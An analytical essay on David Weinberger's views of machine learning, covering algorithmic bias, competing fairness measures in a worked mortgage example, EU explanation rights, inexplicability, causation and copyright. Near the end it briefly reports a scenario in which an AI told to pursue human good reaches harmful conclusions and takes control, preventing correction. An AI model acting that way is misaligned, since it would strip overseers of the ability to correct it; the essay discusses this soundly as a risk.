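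In Weinberger's hiring example, the bias comes from the data. If a company trains a model on its past employees to sort job applications, the model is likely to "learn" that being a woman doesn't go with being a senior manager. Amazon had this problem with an experimental recruiting tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and it abandoned the project. Weinberger recommends cleaning the data, involving a diverse group of people at every stage and using tools that show which factors influence a model's decisions. Those tools give a partial explanation, so even his remedies require some view of how the model works.

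The bus example best supports Weinberger's argument. A city asks a system for the most efficient routes and gets buses that carry more people faster, partly because the system cuts stops in poorer districts. People can see what went wrong without understanding the model, because the harm is visible on the route map and the fault is in the goal the city set. But publishing the goal in advance wouldn't have helped much, since "efficient routes" sounds harmless and somebody still had to think of counting stops by neighborhood. This is why he told Irish Tech News that entire communities should take part in planning and deploying these systems.

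### Having to say what fairness means

Weinberger also sees a benefit in machine learning's need for precision. A program can't apply a vague idea of fairness, so people who want a fair model have to say exactly what they mean. He made this argument in *How Machine Learning Pushes Us to Define Fairness* (*Harvard Business Review*, November 2019). He also gave a talk to Harvard Business School executives, *What fairness can learn from AI* (Weinberger, 2020), which has a video but no transcript. According to the talk's notice, he asked what counts as relevant and which trade-offs fairness requires.

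The fullest version is an essay from 2018 about a Google tool that lets developers try out different fairness measures, which are numerical tests of whether a model treats groups equally. Weinberger, in *Playing with AI Fairness*, imagines a mortgage lender that asks five experts what would be fair to men and women. They give five answers:

- **Group unaware:** ignore sex, and hold everyone to the same standard.
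- **Group thresholds:** allow different standards, for example approving men who are 60% likely to repay and women who are 30% likely, because past bias may make women look riskier than they are.
- **Demographic parity:** approve the same share of male and female applicants.
- **Equal opportunity:** approve the same share of the men and women who would repay.
- **Equal accuracy:** be right equally often about men and women, counting both approvals and refusals.

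An invented example shows how these conflict. 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. If it must approve 50 of each and picks the best prospects, the equal approval rates produce unequal error rates, because it refuses 10 creditworthy men but no creditworthy women, and lends to 10 women who will default. Approving 60 of each would avoid refusing anyone creditworthy, but then 20 women would default.

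| Measure | 60 men, 40 women | 50 of each | 60 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group unaware | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Group thresholds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Demographic parity | Not met: 60% and 40% | Met | Met |
| Equal opportunity | Met | Not met: 83% and 100% | Met |
| Equal accuracy | Met | Met: 90% each | Not met: 100% and 80% |

The middle column shows the limits of a single measure. The lender is right about 90 men and 90 women, but all its mistakes about men deny loans to people who would have repaid, while all its mistakes about women give people loans they can't repay. Equal opportunity equalizes the share of creditworthy men and women who get loans, and doesn't restrict how many bad risks get them. Weinberger's essay makes a mistake here too, saying that equal opportunity makes the lender wrong about the same share of approved men and approved women. He admitted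 on his blog that his explanations were less clear than he would have liked.

The dispute over COMPAS was similar. Its makers replied to ProPublica that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race. Both sides were largely right about the numbers, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why. For any group,

wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

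Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending gets the same results for two groups on two measures. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend. A third measure is the share of people who don't reoffend but are flagged anyway. That share is 40% if half the group reoffends, and 27% if 40% of the group does. As long as the tool makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates, it can't equalize all three measures. *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending* (Lee and Floridi, 2020) likewise treats fairness as a matter of unavoidable trade-offs instead of an absolute condition.

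Weinberger told the mortgage story again in the 2024 interview, this time as a management meeting. The lender has checked its data and removed sex and everything that might stand in for it, but few women reach the top tier of applicants. The AI specialist offers to adjust the thresholds to produce any split the managers want. Someone objects that a gender-blind system is already fair. Weinberger answers that it is fair in one sense out of perhaps a dozen or twenty, and that people are "very uncomfortable giving the exact number" they want. The law limits their choice more than he suggests, since an American lender that set a lower threshold for women would generally violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

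He also told McConnell, wrongly, that philosophers paid "zero attention to fairness" until the 1970s. Aristotle discussed when equal shares are just, and John Rawls published "Justice as Fairness" in 1958. But few philosophers ever had to quantify fairness.

The argument continues after people pick a measure. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Where fairness ends* uses the same mortgage example and points out that the concept of fairness stops being much help once everyone agrees a result is unfair. People then have to discuss how much risk to put on the lender, how badly a default hurts a borrower, and how much it matters to society that more women own homes. In the invented case, these questions would decide between approving 50 of each and 60 of each.

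### What European law requires

European legislators have gone further toward requiring explanations than Weinberger wanted, but not as far as he feared. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that seriously affect someone and are made by software without meaningful human involvement. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and in most such cases they can demand human review and contest the decision.

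Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used the data to reach the result, and that a complex formula didn't qualify. It suggested that it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the outcome. A company can work this out even for an opaque model, by changing the inputs and running it again. This approach is close to what Seltzer proposed, and Dwork's reply to her applies to it too.

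Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people harmed by a decision based on a "high-risk" system's output, even if a human made the final decision. They can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation doesn't have to trace a result through a neural network. The high-risk list covers most of Weinberger's examples, including hiring, credit and some uses in the courts.

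It isn't clear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, that law postponed obligations on high-risk uses such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a delay to most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it started on time. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in Chapter III. Until this is settled, someone turned down by an algorithm can rely more safely on the GDPR.

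## How his emphasis changed with the audience and after 2019

Accountability took up only part of Weinberger's 2019 interviews, and the other topics depended largely on the interviewer. Rachel Salaman interviewed him for Mind Tools, and because her audience was managers, she asked about strategy, product design and progress. He told her that military strategy in the modern sense dates only from the 19th century, when people came to believe that general laws governed even the behavior of armies, and that business strategy is only decades old. A ten-year plan makes sense if the future is stable enough to know, and he thought companies were losing confidence that it was. He recommended open platforms, common industry standards and sometimes cooperation with competitors. His example was Tesla and Toyota, which had opened their patents to help build a new market.

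After almost 350 episodes of Community Broadband Bits, Christopher Mitchell felt he had never explained very well why internet access mattered. Weinberger's answer, in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance transcript, is largely about hyperlinks. The author of a book decides what belongs to its subject, but on the web anyone can link any idea to any other. He thinks the limits of paper are largely why people came to see knowledge as settled and concise. He admitted that the internet had done harm, and that the early web had seemed like a dream to him partly because people like him had made it. But he worried that people might let the internet go if they forgot its benefits.

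On Hidden Forces, Demetri Kofinas was after the philosophy of prediction, to judge by his show notes, which compare learned models to oracles.

These differences come mainly from the hosts. Weinberger gave Salaman and Mitchell the same account of machine learning and the same hiring example, and the two transcripts don't contradict each other. But he decided for himself how much to dwell on harm. He told Salaman that stressing the positive was "a choice". He told Mitchell that other people had covered the internet's harms well and that he had nothing to add. Five years later he gave Jane McConnell the same reason for caring more about how AI changes ideas of fairness than about the damage unfair systems do. It's sensible for writers to divide the work this way, but a manager who listens to only one interview won't hear what the other writers have said about harm.

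### From prediction to control

Weinberger described the main change in his work to McConnell in 2024, saying that over the previous five years or so he had come to terms with how much philosophy mattered to him and had let more of it into his writing. He was also publishing much less, partly because he had grown anxious about how people would receive his work.

Byron Reese pushed him in this direction early, in an April 2020 interview for GigaOm's *Voices in AI*, by asking what intelligence is. Weinberger said he seriously tries not to define it. He thought people could use the word "intelligence" perfectly well without a precise definition, as they do "life". He suggested that people who ask whether a machine is intelligent may want to know whether it's doing something cognitively advanced, or whether they have to care what happens to it. Nobody calls an abacus intelligent, although people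 count with it. He thought people were more tempted to wonder about a machine when they couldn't see how it worked. If so, opacity alone can make a machine seem to have a mind, which is a good reason to distrust that impression.

He told Reese he suspected that machines can't have an inner life or care what happens to them. But he admitted he was "pretty confused" about the question, and said he objected philosophically to the idea of an inner life even though he had just used it. Neither Salaman nor Mitchell had asked him about consciousness in 2019, so these remarks don't revise what he said then.

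A bigger shift came with a 2022 talk in Bielefeld, Germany, which he turned into an essay for the journal *Sociologica*. In *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger (2023) argues that Western culture treats the world as a resource to control, and that explanations support this by helping people manipulate things and by letting them believe that understanding the world makes them its rightful masters. Anyone who thinks like this will see an inexplicable machine as a failure. Weinberger replies that explanations are only tools. He writes that explicability is not a property of the universe "any more than being edible is," but that inexplicability is.

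His evidence comes from what he calls the Kingdom of Accidents, the events whose causes are definite but too many and too tangled to trace, and which usually nobody has a reason to trace. Scientists can predict to within minutes when a space probe will pass Pluto, but nobody can fully explain why a particular group of people was in a crosswalk this morning. Learned models do surprisingly well with events like these because they can combine many tiny relationships. A retailer might use one to guess which book a customer will buy next from everything she has ever bought and how quickly she is moving her mouse today. Weinberger wants people to notice that these models work, even when they are alarmed that "we don't know how it works".

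The comparison with food creates a problem for Weinberger. Whether something is edible or inedible depends on who is eating. If explanations are tools, whether an event is explicable or inexplicable likewise depends on who wants the explanation and what for. He says himself that an explanation only has to be accurate enough for the task. A physicist can explain how long a coin takes to fall from the Leaning Tower of Pisa while ignoring the air stirred by nearby pigeons. He can still make the more modest claim that a great many events will always be impossible to explain in detail.

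In some ways he had become more cautious. In 2021 he had called inexplicability a truth, not a drawback. Now he allowed that something may be inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet, and that a model's complexity only sometimes reflects the world's. He also came to accept research on interpretability, which tries to make models easier to understand. He compared this position to wanting to preserve wilderness without opposing eco-friendly housing. In January 2018 he had warned that demands for transparency could make AI artificially stupid, although he was objecting to general requirements on AI systems, not to interpretability research.

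Weinberger's new point is a moral hope that people who see machines succeed by attending to particulars may come to value differences more and become less arrogant about general rules. He calls this conclusion "unsupported and irresponsible", and his own retail example counts against it. A shop that tracks how quickly a woman moves her mouse pays very close attention to what makes her different, but it does so to sell her things. He concedes that machine learning extends human control, and it might do so without making anyone humbler.

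Weinberger wrote about particulars for very different readers. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he published an article in the journal *Philosophies* in February 2024 that looked at machine learning through the ethics of care, a feminist framework that starts from the needs and relationships of particular people rather than general rules. Five months later, he wrote in *Harvard Business Review* about what AI's ability to parse details means for strategy, supply chains and managing talent. A care ethicist would ask whether attention to particulars is for the sake of the person who receives it, which is not usually the first concern in managing a supply chain.

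Weinberger also fits one idea to many audiences in his talks. Weinberger (2023) opened a NISO conference with *Unanticipated Metadata in the Age of the Net*, a talk about the labels people attach to information. NISO develops technical standards for libraries and publishers. The same year he spoke to executives in Cannes at a summit run by the technology consultancy Sogeti. Pepping (2023), in *EXECUTIVE SUMMIT ’23*, gives the talk's title as "Knowledge without Understanding" and says the organizers were aiming for an optimistic scenario. The Drop Times' *Knowledge without Understanding* (2024) announces a March 2024 keynote with the same title and a darker subtitle, "The Light Cast by Our AI Nightmares".

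### Smiling Aztecs

Weinberger recorded his conversation with McConnell a few days after American regulators restored net neutrality, which puts it around the end of April 2024. By then ChatGPT had made language models famous, and he had a new example. He told her about a Reddit user who had asked Midjourney, an image generator, for selfies of people from various periods and cultures. The conquistadors had big smiles, and so did the Aztec warriors they were killing. Some people on Reddit were delighted to see that humans are all the same, but someone else replied that AI thinks we are all Americans.

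Weinberger drew on an essay by the writer Jenka Gurfinkel (spelled "Janka" in the transcript) about how the meaning of a smile varies between cultures. In Russia, he said, smiling at a stranger can seem suspicious. Native American leaders did not smile for photographs in the 1860s, but they grin in the generated pictures.

This bias is subtler than the one in his hiring example. It comes from the number of smiling Americans in the data, so no single photograph has to be biased. Weinberger couldn't decide what the designers should do about it. Someone who asks for a selfie probably wants smiles, and a system that applied historical knowledge might disappoint them. This doesn't matter much for the Aztecs, since no one will mistake a picture of an Aztec taking a selfie for a historical record. The pictures of Native American leaders are more worrying, because real photographs of them exist and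 people could mistake the false ones for real.

Weinberger then asked ChatGPT for a similar selfie, and also asked how the meaning of smiles has varied. It wrote a good short article with six examples, including the Aztecs. To Weinberger this showed that the system can produce a fact without having it available for other tasks. He said a language model has learned only how likely one word is to follow another, and "doesn't have any knowledge, none at all".

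The example doesn't show that much. ChatGPT at the time passed requests for pictures to a separate image generator, so the model that wrote about smiles wasn't the one that drew them. People also fail to apply what they know. An illustrator who knows that Aztecs wouldn't have grinned at a camera might still draw them grinning if a client asked for a selfie.

There is also better evidence about what language models contain. The model in Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California had evidently stored something about states and their capitals in a form it could connect with other things, which Weinberger said such models lack. By 2026 language models were also finding new mathematical proofs, and it's hard to see how they could do that with only the habits of human word use.

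His denial seems to conflict with his 2017 *Wired* essay, which has the headline "Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand". Editors usually write headlines, but Weinberger himself lists the essay as "Alien Knowledge". The two positions are compatible if the knowledge belongs to the people who use the machine, just as a thermometer lets me know the temperature without knowing anything itself. This reading fits the essay's argument that the justification for a belief may now lie outside human heads, and it fits the title "Knowledge without Understanding", but it doesn't fit the headline's claim that the machines have the knowledge.

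The technology had also changed. In 2017 he was writing about systems that choose moves in a game or predict disease, which are judged by whether their output is right. A chatbot's sentences sound like a person telling you what she knows, which raises the question of whether it has an inner life. But in 2020 Weinberger had told Reese that words have uses and that trying to define them too precisely can be a mistake. By that standard, "none at all" is too strict, because it can be useful to say that a model knows the capital of Texas even if it has no inner life.

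### Correlation without causes

Weinberger also told McConnell that machine learning "doesn't know a thing about a cause and effect". A model can find that smoking and lung cancer go together, he said, but not which causes which. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 200 smoke, 30 have lung cancer, and 24 of those 30 are smokers. The chance that a person picked at random both smokes and has cancer comes out the same from either direction:

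chance of smoking × chance of cancer among smokers = 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.024

chance of cancer × chance of smoking among people with cancer = 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.024

Someone with only these totals can predict cancer from smoking or smoking from cancer, but can't tell which causes the other. Dates in the records would help, because they would show that the smoking usually came first. Researchers built the case against cigarettes partly by following smokers and non-smokers for years.

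He also applied the point to language models, where it is weaker. Their training text includes many statements that smoking causes lung cancer, and they get the direction of causation right when asked. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer also learned it by being told, so the objection that the models only repeat the claim without grasping it could be made about those people too.

If Weinberger is right about causes, however, his earlier argument has a problem. He told Mitchell in 2019 that learned models seem to be truer representations of how the world works. In the 2023 essay he says that everything in the Kingdom of Accidents has definite causes. A model that captures only correlations would then miss something basic about the world, however many particulars it included. He could reply that the model has the right shape, a vast web of small influences, and lacks only the information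 about which things cause which. But people need that information to predict what will happen if they change something. A hospital can use a correlation to find patients at risk, but it needs to know the causes to decide how to treat them.

### Power, copyright and catastrophe

In May 2025 Weinberger appeared on The Road to Accountable AI, a podcast hosted by the law and business professor Kevin Werbach. According to the show notes, Weinberger and Werbach ended by discussing the tension between the decentralization that internet advocates had long championed and the concentration of AI in a few large firms. They also discussed copyright. The notes describe Weinberger's view on copyright as controversial without stating what it is.

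He was already worried about powerful companies in 2019, when he told Salaman that people depended on social platforms whose interests didn't match their own. He was more trusting about AI. He said that, as far as he knew, all the major software companies were "hyper-aware" of bias, and he hoped most large companies were looking into remedies. He was working for Google at the time. His jobs there had ended by May 2025, but that doesn't prove that leaving changed his mind.

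Copyright is an awkward subject for *Everyday Chaos* because the two technologies the book celebrates, the web and machine learning, distribute power so differently. Anyone can add a link to the web, but only a few organizations can afford to train the largest models. Making developers pay for everything they train on could widen that gap, since the richest firms will find it easiest to pay, though authors would gain some control and income. If developers can use everything for free, small companies and universities have a better chance of competing, but authors lose a say in what happens to their work. Weinberger and his hosts on another podcast in 2026 therefore had good reason to ask whether copyright is the right tool for regulating training data.

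Plutopia News Network released the podcast episode *David Weinberger on AI* on 10 February 2026. The show notes describe AI's strengths, especially in recognizing patterns, and then list hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias, corporate power, energy use, failures of facial recognition and lost jobs. The notes for an earlier Plutopia episode, about *Everyday Chaos*, mention none of these dangers. They are about embracing chaos and learning to flourish in it.

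Both episodes are from the same podcast, so a difference in audience probably doesn't explain the contrast. But the show notes list topics rather than his opinions, and by 2026 almost any interviewer would have asked about energy and jobs. The episodes are therefore good evidence that the conversation about AI had changed, but weaker evidence that Weinberger's own views had changed.

He and his hosts also discussed keeping a "human in the loop" in medicine and justice, meaning that a person reviews a system's recommendation before anyone acts on it. This is harder when nobody can tell how the system reached its recommendation. A doctor who disagrees with an opaque model can only weigh her own judgment against its track record. If the model is usually right in such cases, overruling it will on average hurt her patients, but if she never overrules it, her review can't protect them from its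 mistakes.

In the notes, he is "less focused on sci-fi doom", but his own words on catastrophic risk are more careful. In the passage that Plutopia News Network quotes, he is "less concerned about machine learning AI becoming conscious and consciously hostile to us", though he adds that he may be wrong. He also describes a scenario, which he attributes to "very knowledgeable and responsible people", where AI takes over in "a non-malignant way". People tell a system to do only what is good for humans, and it comes to very bad conclusions about what that is. He says he "cannot evaluate the risk" of this.

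In his bus example, too, a system does harm by pursuing the goal people gave it, but the city can look at the map and put the stops back. Weinberger's approach to accountability depends on people being able to correct mistakes afterwards. If a system had enough control to prevent that, checking its results would come too late, and people would have a strong reason to understand it beforehand, even if that made it less accurate.

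### Understanding ourselves through our machines

Throughout these years, Weinberger has held that people understand themselves and their world through the dominant technology of their time. He told McConnell that people saw the universe as clockwork once they had fine clocks. They thought of their minds in terms of pressure after the steam engine, and as information processors after the computer. He asks how machine learning will change the way people understand themselves and their world.

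In 2019 Weinberger told Mitchell his "secret hope" that people would come to think of their own minds as probabilistic, like machine learning. Machine learning always deals in probabilities, so a system that labels photographs might report with 92% confidence that a picture shows a cat. People might likewise attach a confidence level to each of their beliefs and recognize that all of them are uncertain. Mitchell said he already did this when he gave advice. Weinberger himself then objected that the internet rewards outrageous statements.

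Another objection is that the machines' confidence levels aren't very reliable. They are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 92% of the answers with a score of 92% are right. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that many modern neural networks were overconfident. Most people now meet machine learning as a chatbot. A language model does compute probabilities, but they are for the next piece of text, not the chance that a statement is true. Users normally see fluent prose instead of these probabilities. Because that prose often sounds equally certain about everything, people who modeled their thinking on it would not become humbler.

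Weinberger noticed part of this problem, telling McConnell that companies had spent a lot of money making chatbots seem human. That complicates his larger idea, because clocks weren't designed to resemble people. The influence also ran from brains to machines from the start. Neural networks got their name and basic design from a simplified picture of brain cells, so comparing brains to neural networks is partly circular.

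His examples show that technologies supply metaphors, but it's harder to show that the metaphors change what people believe. A person can talk about letting off steam without holding any theory of the mind, and in hindsight it's easy to pick out the machines that influenced the language.

By 2024 he put more emphasis on people forming better beliefs together. He recalled teaching students to spot bad arguments in the early 1980s, when Americans got their news from three television networks. If a source is mostly reliable, he told McConnell, removing the errors leaves you with something to believe. With countless competing sources it doesn't, so he thought schools should teach students how to come to believe things, which he expected them to do in conversation with one another. He said it would take a generation to work out what to do about AI in education. In an article for *Popular Science*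 that the Berkman Klein Center dates to December 2025, he proposed using AI to teach students to reason through dialogue.

He also told McConnell that he had been working for several years on a book proposal. The book would ask what creativity, free will, knowledge and causality look like in the light of AI, and even what a thing is, the subject of his doctoral dissertation. He admitted it was too early to know, but said, "I don't feel like waiting." Weinberger puts similar questions to a business audience in *In Light of Ai*, on a web page that advertises his talks. They include what counts as success and when following rules is a terrible mistake.

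The book's title is *Beautiful Particulars*. Popular Science announced it for October 2026 from MIT Press, and Harvard Book Store scheduled a talk about it for 10 November. The store's description covers nearly the same concepts he listed for McConnell and includes the smiling Aztecs. It also includes the question of whether an AI that became conscious but had no body could make good moral decisions. AI consciousness is hypothetical in that question, which is compatible with the doubts he expressed to Reese in 2020.

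Harvard Book Store's description of *Beautiful Particulars*, though, loses some of Weinberger's caution. It says the idea of AI is already reshaping how people think about themselves and their world, while the version on Massive Bookshop's page says it "may already be" doing so.
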